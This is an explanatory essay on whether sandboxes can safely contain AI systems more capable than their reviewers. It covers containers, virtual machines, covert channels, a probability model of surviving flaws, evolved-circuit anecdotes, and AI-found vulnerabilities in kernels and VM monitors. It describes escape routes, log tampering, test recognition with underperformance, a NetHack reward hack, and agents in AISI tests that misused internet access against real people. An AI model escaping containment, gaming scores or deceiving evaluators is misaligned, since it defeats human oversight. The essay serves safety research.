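# Studying an opaque AI safely when its sandbox may have flaws that only a superintelligence would see

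## What does it mean to study an opaque AI system in a sandbox?

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the program inside it can reach or change. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run code they have no reason to trust, and AI researchers now use them to find out what a new system can do before anyone relies on it. When a model under test tries to run code, the code runs inside the sandbox, away from real systems and data. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The sandbox is one part of containment, which covers everything that keeps a system from affecting the outside without permission, including software, hardware, network rules, buildings and people.

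Researchers study a system to learn whether it is safe, and they have to contain it to study it safely. But they cannot judge the containment without knowing what the system can do, which is one of the things they set out to learn. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) describe this difficulty for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. They argue that once a system is at least as intelligent as its testers, the tests themselves may be unsafe.

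The circle already matters for large AI systems, though it hardly matters for ordinary software, whose developers can read the source code and have a fair idea of what it will do. A new round of training may produce capabilities that nobody anticipated, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*, and the existing controls may be too weak for them. Evaluators may also relax some safeguards on purpose to observe behaviour that the safeguards would suppress, so a system can be least restrained when it is least understood.

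This circularity is most severe for a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including finding security flaws. Current models are not superintelligent, since they outperform experts at some tasks but fall well short at others. The question here is what researchers can conclude about a sandbox when the system inside is more capable than current models and may be better than the researchers at finding the sandbox's flaws.

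### Why the system is opaque, and how to get information out of it

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function. Large models have billions of parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from more or less random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whichever direction improves the output. The resulting system is called opaque because its makers can copy it, run it and inspect every parameter, yet still be unable to tell from the parameters what the system has learned or why it acts as it does. A programmer can find the line of a conventional program that checks a password, but a single skill in a network usually draws on a great many parameters,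 each of which also takes part in a great many other skills.

Extraction means getting knowledge, algorithms or facts about a system's own workings from the system, and researchers can do this in three ways. The first is simply to ask it. This works well when they can check the answer independently, as with a mathematical proof, but badly for questions about the system itself, because the answer is another output of the network they do not understand, and a false account may read just like a true one.

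Researchers can also test behaviour by setting the system tasks and watching what it does. Many such tests now involve agents, which are models that act in many steps through tools. Lu contrasts this with ordinary software testing, where a program that fails a test does not redesign its strategy halfway through to get a better score. An agent may do that. It can plan again, try another tool, write a new one or hand part of the work to another agent. Evaluators typically fix the goal and leave the method open, so in every run the agent searches for a method that succeeds, and that method may exploit a gap in the sandbox. This can happen even if the agent does not resent its confinement or aim to escape.

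The remaining way is to analyse the system's internals, which is what interpretability researchers do. They run the network on chosen inputs, record the intermediate numbers and look for patterns that track something meaningful, such as whether a statement is true. Then they alter those numbers and check whether the output changes as predicted, which helps to distinguish causes from correlations. Most of this work requires running the network, although some researchers hope to turn networks into readable code and study that instead.

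How much access the system needs depends on how researchers study it. If they ask it questions, it needs a text channel and a person to read its answers. Behavioural tests require tools and something for the tools to act on. Analysing its internals gives researchers deep access to the system, but the system need not have any tools.

### The layers, and what each depends on

In AISI's toolkit, the model runs outside the sandbox, and control software that is also outside sends the model's commands in. The sandbox confines the effects of those commands, but the model's hardware and the control software need separate protection. AISI identifies attacks from the sandbox on the control software as a future risk. It divides isolation into three parts: which tools a model may use, how well the host computer is protected from the model, and what the model can reach over a network.

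The lightest common layer is a container, which gives a program its own view of the files and processes on a computer. All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory, files and devices, so their isolation depends on that kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel. A program that took control of this kernel would still have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the software that maintains the imitation, before it reached the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) bases the security case for small virtual machines on this extra step. The sandbox then depends on the monitor and the processor beneath it, rather than on the host's kernel as a container does.

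Neither layer determines what may pass over the network. Prasakis draws two boundaries around an agent, one with the host computer and one with the internet and other machines. A strong virtual machine does little to protect the second if the network rules let the wrong traffic out. Those rules depend on the software that enforces them, the person who wrote the list of permitted destinations, and the permitted services themselves, since an agent may misuse a service it is allowed to contact.

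An air gap removes the network connection. Security then depends on what people carry in and out, which devices have radios, and who has a key to the room. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that disconnection also doesn't protect the monitoring equipment or the test results from tampering.

The last layer is the staff, who install the software, read the output and can give the system access to the outside. *The AGI Containment Problem* counts them among the weak points, since a system that cannot break out of the sandbox might persuade somebody to do something dangerous on its behalf. The model's training and instructions are a poor substitute for any of these layers. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards.

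Adding layers of containment helps. Lu recommends putting the sandbox inside an independently enforced outer boundary, with monitors between the two, so that evaluators can watch an agent cross the inner boundary while the outer one still protects the world. The boundaries need to be independent because two that share a flaw can fail together. Lu also argues that a containment system need not be as intelligent as the AI it contains, since a rule that blocks every connection to the internet does not have to understand the agent's plan. The argument is good, though Lu grants that it does not extend to every safety property. It also covers only the rule as written. The machinery that enforces the rule may have a flaw, and the agent's intelligence matters a great deal to whether it finds one.

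### Five terms from computer security

The *trusted base* is the hardware, software and people that must all work correctly for the containment to hold. For valuables in a hotel safe, it includes the lock, the bolts in the wall and the night manager who knows the override code. Good engineering can shrink a trusted base but not eliminate it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) moves the software that polices an agent into a second virtual machine, which the hardware isolates from the agent's own. The trusted base still includes the processor, its firmware, and everything in the second machine, including its kernel and logging service.

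A *threat model* states what an adversary is assumed to be able to do. Someone buying a bicycle lock, for example, usually has in mind a thief with bolt cutters and half a minute, not one with a power tool and a whole afternoon. The threat model in *Airlock* is severe in some respects, since it gives the agent full control of its own virtual machine and allows the host computer to collude with it, but it excludes physical attacks and the misuse of remote services that the agent is authorised to use. A security guarantee holds only under such assumptions. For a superintelligence, they are hard to write down at all, because the keepers would have to set a limit on abilities that they do not have and may not be able to imagine.

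A *misconfiguration* is a fault in how people set a system up, such as a working burglar alarm that nobody switched on. An *unknown vulnerability*, often called a zero-day, is a flaw in the product itself that neither the defenders nor its makers know about, such as a lock design that opens to a trick its manufacturer never discovered. With enough care, keepers can find a misconfiguration by comparing the setup with what they intended, but they have no similar reference for finding flaws that nobody has discovered.

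A *covert channel* is a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. For example, a burglar can watch an electricity meter to tell whether a family is on holiday. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* describes a program that sends Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to have closed every covert channel. An agent working with the host could still signal through the timing of its requests or competition for shared resources.

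### From confined programs to contained AI

The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson's (1973) *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which is not about AI. Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from touching anything else, but it may still pass the data to its owner. This is harder to detect than a program doing its job badly, because a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas bad work leaves wrong answers as evidence.

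Lampson sorted possible leaks by the path they take. Some use storage, such as a temporary file that the owner can also open. Others use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, whose details could encode a few bits. Covert channels include the program's effect on the machine's load, which another program can observe as a change in speed. Total isolation would stop all of these leaks, but it would prevent the confined program from calling any other program, including the operating system, which Lampson thought quite impractical. He proposed instead that anything the confined program calls must be confined or trusted, and that the trusted supervisor, roughly today's kernel, must block every channel.

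He argued that this was possible because the channels, though surprisingly numerous, are finite. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity, and for the sake of argument he treated the examples he had thought of as a sufficient list. That may be reasonable when the adversary is a human programmer, but it seems much less so when the adversary might think of more channels.

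Another of his remedies, which he called masking, fails for AI for a different reason. Under masking, the customer fixes in advance what goes into each legitimate or covert channel, for instance by working out the bill from published prices. Researchers cannot do this with an AI system's answers, because if they could specify the answers beforehand, they would not need to run the system. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in 2010 about raising advanced AI in a simulated world. He argued that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because merely observing it lets information out.

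Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to formalise Chalmers's problem, named it the AI confinement problem, and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the system. Elsewhere he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes for a little more time to find a permanent solution. The 2017 guidelines likewise treat containment as a tool for testing and development rather than a lasting answer. Some of the people who have worked longest on AI containment, then, hoped it might hold a superintelligence long enough for researchers to learn something, but never promised that it would do so indefinitely.

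That purpose explains why *The AGI Containment Problem* gives containment two aims. The system must have no unauthorised effect on its surroundings, and the researchers' observations of it must stay trustworthy. Discussions of escape often omit the second aim. A system could defeat it without leaving the sandbox, by altering the logs or by recognising a test (evaluation awareness) and behaving differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. Lu's partial remedy is to send the monitoring records out through a one-way channel, so that the agent never learns what the evaluators are looking for.

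The two aims can conflict. A bare, sealed environment limits what can go wrong, but it looks like a test. Making it more realistic gives more trustworthy results and also gives the system more to break. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had given agents internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools, and that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after some agents used that access against real people. Untrustworthy observations also bring back the original circular problem. If a system shows less than it can do because it has recognised the test, researchers will underestimate it and build the next sandbox for a weaker system than the one they have.

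## Why might a more capable system see flaws that its keepers miss?

A sandbox built for a weaker system than the one inside it may still hold, since a system can only get out through a flaw that exists. The reason for doubt is the gap in ability between the system and the people who check the sandbox. Several writers have argued from this gap, and their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Real sandboxes contain flaws.
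2. The people who build and review a sandbox find only some of its flaws.
3. A more capable system finds more of the rest, including flaws of kinds that nobody thought to look for.
4. One flaw is enough to let the system out.
5. The system may have a reason to use it.

If all of this is right, a system far more capable than its keepers may escape a sandbox in which they can find no flaws. How likely that is depends on how well each premise holds.

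There is good evidence that real sandboxes contain flaws. *The AGI Containment Problem* pointed out in 2016 that people were still finding flaws in operating-system sandboxes and in the leading virtual machine software, including some that let a program inside reach the host computer. The software was already in use when these flaws came to light, which suggests that people find only some of the flaws, and nobody knows what share is still unfound.

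We can also test whether a more capable system finds more flaws, at least of familiar kinds, and AI systems have already found some that human experts missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers. In one, researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon game NetHack. The scoring program recorded success in 40% of attempts, though the agent never went near the Oracle. Instead, it ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters change their appearance at random, and waited until one beside it looked like the Oracle. The loophole was in a scoring rule rather than a security boundary, but earlier algorithms tested in the same game had not found it. The researchers guessed that their agent explored more deeply because a language model had helped to shape its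 rewards.

Whether one flaw is enough for the system to escape depends on the containment's design. If the containment has several independent layers, escaping may take several flaws. But some flaws bypass layers, as *The AGI Containment Problem* warns. For example, a flaw in the software that processes the system's output may lie outside most of the containment.

### A worked example

Suppose a sandbox starts with 20 flaws, any one of which would let a system out. Reviewers catch and repair each flaw with probability 0.95, so on average one flaw remains. The system inside finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.9. The chance that a given flaw survives review and the system then finds it is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The system therefore finds at least one way out with probability 1 − (1 − 0.045)^20, or about 60%.

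If a weaker system in the same sandbox finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.1, the same calculation puts its chance of finding at least one at 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. The reviewers did equally good work in both cases, so a sandbox that has worked well for weaker systems may be a poor choice for a stronger one.

These numbers are invented, and they move a lot when the assumptions change:

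| Assumption | Chance of a way out if the system finds 90% of remaining flaws | Chance if it finds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 10% |
| Reviewers catch 99% of flaws | 17% | 2% |
| The sandbox starts with 5 flaws | 21% | 2% |
| The system must get through two such sandboxes with unrelated flaws | 36% | 1% |
| Reviewers always miss the same flaw and catch the other 19 | 90% | 10% |
| Reviewers miss every flaw 5% of the time and otherwise miss none | 5% | 4% |
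| The sandbox has one extra flaw, of a kind unknown to the reviewers | 96% | 19% |

The basic calculation treats flaws as independent, so reviewers who miss one are no more likely to miss another, and a system that finds one is no more likely to find another. But reviewers share training, tools and habits, so they may all have the same blind spot and miss the same flaw every time. Or each review may be either thorough or botched, and catch every flaw or none. The average catch rate is 95% in both cases, but the risk from the stronger system is 90% with the shared blind spot and 5% with the all-or-nothing reviews. A high average catch rate is therefore little reassurance unless the keepers also know how the misses cluster.

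The flaws that survive a review are the ones people find hard to spot. A system that learned about security mostly from human writing may find them hard to spot too, in which case 0.9 is too high. But if the weaker system gets ten independent runs, its chance of finding any given remaining flaw rises from 10% to 65%, and its chance of finding a way out rises from 10% to 48%.

A second sandbox cuts the weaker system's chance of escaping by a factor of ten, but the stronger system's by less than half. Extra layers are still worth having, but they help less with more capable systems, which are the most important to contain.

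### Kinds of flaw that nobody is looking for

A reviewer may know that programs can misuse memory and still overlook one case in a million lines of code. More reviewers and better tools help catch such cases. They help much less with a flaw of an unknown kind, because the reviewers aren't looking for it and the tools don't test for it. The last row of the table sets their chance of catching such a flaw at zero, and a single one raises the stronger system's chance of finding a way out from 60% to 96%.

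It is hard to give examples of flaws that nobody has thought of, but the nearest thing comes from experiments in evolved hardware, where a blind search found circuits that relied on physical effects the designers had not modelled. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a chip whose circuits a computer can rewire. He wanted a circuit that would output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz signal and another for a 10 kHz signal. This would be easy with a clock, but he allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. The circuit had only 100 logic cells, each of which reacts within a few nanoseconds, and many people thought it couldn't tell apart signals whose cycles last around 100,000 times longer.

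Thompson began with 50 random configurations. A program loaded each one onto the real chip, scored its behaviour, and bred the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked perfectly, as far as he could see on an oscilloscope. He then held individual cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Some of the cells that mattered had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson thought these cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

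The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but not when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of similar anecdotes, adds that the circuit exploited manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

Thompson's explanation of why no engineer would have designed such a circuit also applies to sandboxes. Nobody can calculate every electrical interaction on a chip, so engineers divide it into parts, restrict how the parts may interact, and then reason about the parts as if nothing else were going on. The evolutionary search worked on the physical chip, so it didn't need this simplification. People who review a sandbox simplify in a similar way when they reason about files, processes and network connections.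 *The AGI Containment Problem* describes how this failed in ordinary computing, when programs running inside a web browser's restricted environment could corrupt memory by triggering a hardware fault. The programming language's rules prevented such corruption only if the memory chips worked correctly.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron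 on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant. Reviewers who test a sandbox against a list of known attacks have much the same limitation.

These experiments show that such effects exist and that a search can use them without understanding them. They are weaker evidence of how often a confined system would find a way out like this, because the searches had a lot of help. Thompson's run involved about 250,000 trials on the real chip, each with a score that rewarded small improvements. His earlier attempts, which scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed, and Layzell had to reward mere noise to get evolution started. A system looking for a hole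 in a sandbox may get no credit for nearly finding one, so it would have to make up for the missing feedback by reasoning. Also, no one was trying to keep Layzell's circuits from picking up the radio signals.

Dharna and colleagues, who retell the radio story, conclude that a system able to reach its goal by going outside the sandbox will do so. That conclusion is too strong, because their evidence is a collection of anecdotes chosen for being surprising, which leaves out the times when the constraints held.

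### Strategies the keepers cannot picture

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) named the keepers' problem in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when "we can't hold all of an agent's possibilities inside our own minds". Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot foresee a strong chess program's moves, but can be quite sure that it will not knock over the board. People can master the whole game of noughts and crosses, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that the computer playing the game is still a physical object in a complicated world, and he imagines a program that uses the computer's transistors as a radio to reach the internet. The evolved circuits make this a little more plausible, though they only received signals.

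He also describes a stronger version, in which the agent knows facts that the keepers lack, so they would not recognise a winning plan even if they saw it. Somebody from the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would not see why a sketch of an air conditioner should work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. If so, giving reviewers more colleagues and more time may help them find a flaw that they would recognise, but not one that looks harmless to all of them.

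Whether a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable is an open question even for Yudkowsky. The companion page, *strong uncontainability*, gives arguments on both sides. Some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and earlier generations were wrong about what was possible. But other domains are understood very well. No agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The page leaves open whether, under the best conditions, anyone could reasonably be "more like 20% or 80%" confident that a computational sandbox had contained an AI with no rich output channels.

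Others make the argument less tentatively. In a *Popular Science* interview excerpted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that limits on a superintelligence's capabilities could be useful early in its development. But he doubted that anyone could keep a "super-intelligent genie" in its bottle even briefly. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy calls such limits temporary at best. He reasons from the worst case, as cryptographers do, because a defence that works against the hardest adversary also works against easier ones. He also warns that the worst case people imagine may omit dangers they have not thought of.

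Worst-case reasoning is a sensible way to decide how much protection would be enough, but it does not show how likely a given sandbox is to fail. Yampolskiy has been more hopeful about that elsewhere. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, wrote that almost nobody had yet worked on stopping an AGI from hacking its way out, and they expected cybersecurity tools to reduce the risk substantially.

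### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that a more capable system cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist. In the worked example, there is a 36% chance that the reviewers catch all 20 flaws, leaving nothing for even a perfect searcher to find. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the more general argument that some domains limit what any amount of intelligence can achieve.

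Defenders of the argument can agree with all of this and still reply that the keepers cannot tell a sandbox without holes from one whose holes they have missed. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has a mathematical proof, given certain axioms, or that "I can't see any way to do that". Keepers who call escape impossible without a proof are using the word in the second, weaker sense, and their failure to see a way out is weaker evidence the further the system's abilities exceed theirs. The objection is correct, but it doesn't tell anyone whether to trust a particular sandbox.

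Boxing an AI is easy if nobody needs to use it. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that one could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. But such an AI would be useless, and any channel that makes it useful could also let it do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies are connecting their systems to the internet anyway, though this bears on whether people will use boxes rather than whether boxes work.

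This reply is stronger against a company that wants new inventions than against researchers who want to know how a system works. The researchers may need only a narrow channel, and a simple box with a narrow channel may have few flaws. Starting with five flaws instead of 20 lowers the stronger system's chance from 60% to 21%. But the box still has to run a large neural network. *The AGI Containment Problem* noted that graphics processors, the chips that do most of this work, had highly complex built-in software and shared memory with the host computer without the protections that ordinary processors have. It also noted that people had usually written machine learning software with little thought for security. Those observations are ten years old, and engineers can presumably do better if they try. It is still unclear how simple a box can be while running a large model and letting researchers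 study it.

A system that starts out ignorant of the outside world might still learn enough to plan against it. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity turns out to be living in a simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens. The stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second, and after a month and a half people have received a single picture. The next arrives ten years later. From a few such pictures, people work out much of the physics of the aliens' universe. Eventually they trick the aliens into giving them internet access and take over, which takes three days by the aliens' clock and half a billion years by their own.

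The story shows well that people may underestimate how much a faster and cleverer mind could learn from a little data. It is not evidence that a real system could do the same, because the author decided how much the pictures would reveal. The story also acknowledges that a bit carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with, and the opposing side bases its argument on this point.

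In *side channels input versus output*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, davidad argues that keepers can keep a program ignorant of the outside world. Someone outside a computer can learn what it is doing by measuring its timing, sound or magnetic field, but a program inside has no such instruments. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, and the computer runs it correctly, its surroundings cannot affect the result. The program must have no clock, network access or source of randomness. Its inputs, such as games of Go that it plays against itself, must also be equally likely in a very different world.

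Commenters on the post disputed the words "carries it out correctly". Rounding errors can reveal something about how a processor does arithmetic, cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and processors have had flaws that leaked information to programs. One commenter wrote that "it only takes one exploitable bug". Davidad replied that memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and that training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. That gives at most 0.06 expected faults, and any faults would be random anyway.

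That answer seems good for accidental faults but less convincing for faults that a program can itself cause, since nobody can estimate how often those would occur by watching programs that aren't trying to cause them. So the exchange remains undecided for a system trained only on something like Go and run with great care. The objection mostly fails for a language model trained on human writing, because the model has already read about computers, networks and people. Even an ignorant system can affect the outside through its output, as davidad accepts.

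Finally, the system's goals may not lead it to leave. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Failed containment is one, and three others concern the system's goals and whether anything deters it from acting on them. A superintelligence with safe goals could therefore escape without causing a catastrophe.

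The usual argument is that a system may have reasons to leave its sandbox whatever its goals are. Barrett and Baum cite the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even the goal of playing chess well could be dangerous, because a system might hoard the world's resources to play better. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a hypothetical AGI whose only goal is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number the game can store. If a still higher score were possible outside the game, the AGI would have a reason to break into the computer running it. It would not be hostile to its keepers and might not even know they existed.

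The Mario example assumes a system that pursues its score single-mindedly, but it cannot show that trained networks do this. Researchers who want to study a new system won't know whether it does, and its opacity makes that hard to find out. They can test what the system seems to want, but *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for.

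## Has AI already found flaws that human experts missed?

AI has already found many flaws that human experts missed. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, an AI company that announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and used the model to search widely used software for flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, that an attacker could have used to crash machines over a network. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, that gave outsiders complete control of some servers.

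A third flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was much less serious, but it is better evidence that experts had missed something. Testers have fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated video files to see what makes it crash, and researchers have written papers on how to test such software. The underlying mistake dates from 2003. It became a security flaw when developers reorganised the code in 2010, and every tool and reviewer since then had missed it.

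The search needed little expert guidance. Anthropic's staff put each program in a container with no internet access, asked the model to find a flaw, and ran many copies at once on different files. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues think this scale explains much of why the model found flaws that experts had missed, because a model can check even the files that people skip on the assumption that "obviously someone would have checked that before".

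AI's ability to find software flaws is recent. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. A model may remember flaws that were already public, so old flaws that were unknown until a model found them are better evidence.

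Mozilla searched its Firefox browser for security flaws with two Anthropic models of different ability. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then led to 271 in Firefox 150. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that some of those flaws were up to 20 years old. The increase roughly fits the argument about more capable systems, but Mozilla was also improving its search methods, so the change of model may not explain all of it.

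There is much weaker evidence that AI has found kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to look for. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. He also doubts that future models will uncover kinds of vulnerability that humans can't understand. Experts seem to have missed these flaws because they had too much code to read, and they could understand the flaws once somebody pointed them out. However, Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because tools can easily confirm them. Such a search will mostly find familiar kinds of flaw, so its results are weak evidence about whether other kinds exist.

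### Flaws in the parts of a sandbox

Some of these flaws were in software that people use to build sandboxes. In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen such cases. When they wrote, developers had either patched the flaws very recently or not at all. Containers on a Linux machine rely on the same kernel, although attacking it from inside a container may be harder than from an ordinary account. Anthropic's dashboard of findings (2026) also lists a medium-severity flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. The flaw could have let the contents of a container write to the host's files.

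Virtual machines had flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, describes one in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor that cloud companies can use to keep customers' programs apart. Someone with full control of a virtual machine could have crashed the monitor and might have been able to run code on the host. An AI agent may well have that much control over a virtual machine set up for its use. The flaw first appeared in version 1.13.0, so it was not decades old. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747*, an entry in a vulnerability database, credits Anthropic with finding it and lists versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 as unaffected.

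Carlini and colleagues report a similar flaw, still unpatched in April, in a monitor they do not name. The monitor was written in a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, but that protection does not apply to code that works with raw memory, which a monitor has to do to communicate with the hardware. The flaw was in such code, and it let a program inside the virtual machine write to the host's memory. Mythos Preview did not manage to turn this into a working attack beyond a possible crash.

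Browsers are also sandboxes, since they run code from websites that the user has no reason to trust. The model found flaws in every major browser. In one case it combined four flaws to escape both the browser's own sandbox and the operating system's.

These results also show that finding a flaw is not always enough to exploit it. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it still couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. The worked example in the previous section, where any surviving flaw lets the system escape, is therefore too pessimistic for a sandbox with good layers of defence. However, Carlini and colleagues expect layers that work mainly by making attacks tedious to lose much of their value, because models get through tedious work quickly. They expect layers that impose a hard barrier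 to remain useful.

### How reliable are the findings?

Memory errors are fairly easy to confirm, because a checking tool can monitor the program as it runs and report any improper use of memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm, because the program does nothing that a tool would flag as wrong. For instance, it might let in a user who never logged in. Many mistakes in a sandbox's network rules would be logic flaws, so somebody would have to decide what the rules were meant to allow.

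Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce and assess the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. This percentage is a little high because it includes duplicates and flaws that the software's maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

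The model's judgement of severity is less reliable than its judgement of whether a flaw is real. In April, contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model, reports on a larger sample. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that 1,587 (91%) were real but only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical.

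It would be a mistake to apply the 94% rate to all 37,966 candidates, because reports that nobody has checked may be much less reliable. In November the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, which leaves the checking to maintainers. According to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to decide.

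The security writer Bruce Schneier is sceptical for other reasons. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive numbers. But if Schneier is right about the other models, more systems have this ability, which doesn't make sandboxes any safer. VulnCheck, despite its criticism, also calls AI an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities.

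### Why fixes lag behind

Finding a flaw makes a sandbox safer only once somebody fixes it. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and its dashboard listed 629 of them, or about 12%, as patched. VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4% were fixed. Neither count is complete. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch flaws in their own software, the fixes never appear in the ledger.

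People limit how quickly flaws get fixed, because they have to reproduce each one, write the report, design a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic says some maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked it to send reports more slowly. A well-staffed team can go much faster. Mozilla resolved 423 security issues in April 2026, up from a previous monthly record of 76.

Meanwhile, other people may find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says this is happening more often as models improve. From January 2027, the company will therefore generally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. If one model has found an unpatched flaw in a sandbox, another is increasingly likely to be able to find it too.

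Large software companies are releasing more fixes too. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time. VulnCheck counts 442 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic, which is only about 0.5% of the 93,450 that public catalogues had added in 2026 by early November.

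VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic found. This is a good reason not to treat every entry in a database as an emergency. It is less reassuring about a sandbox, because criminals choose profitable flaws and can ignore the rest if they already have an easier way in. A confined system can only use flaws in the software around it, and it may have a lot of time to work on them.

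### Can the keepers search first?

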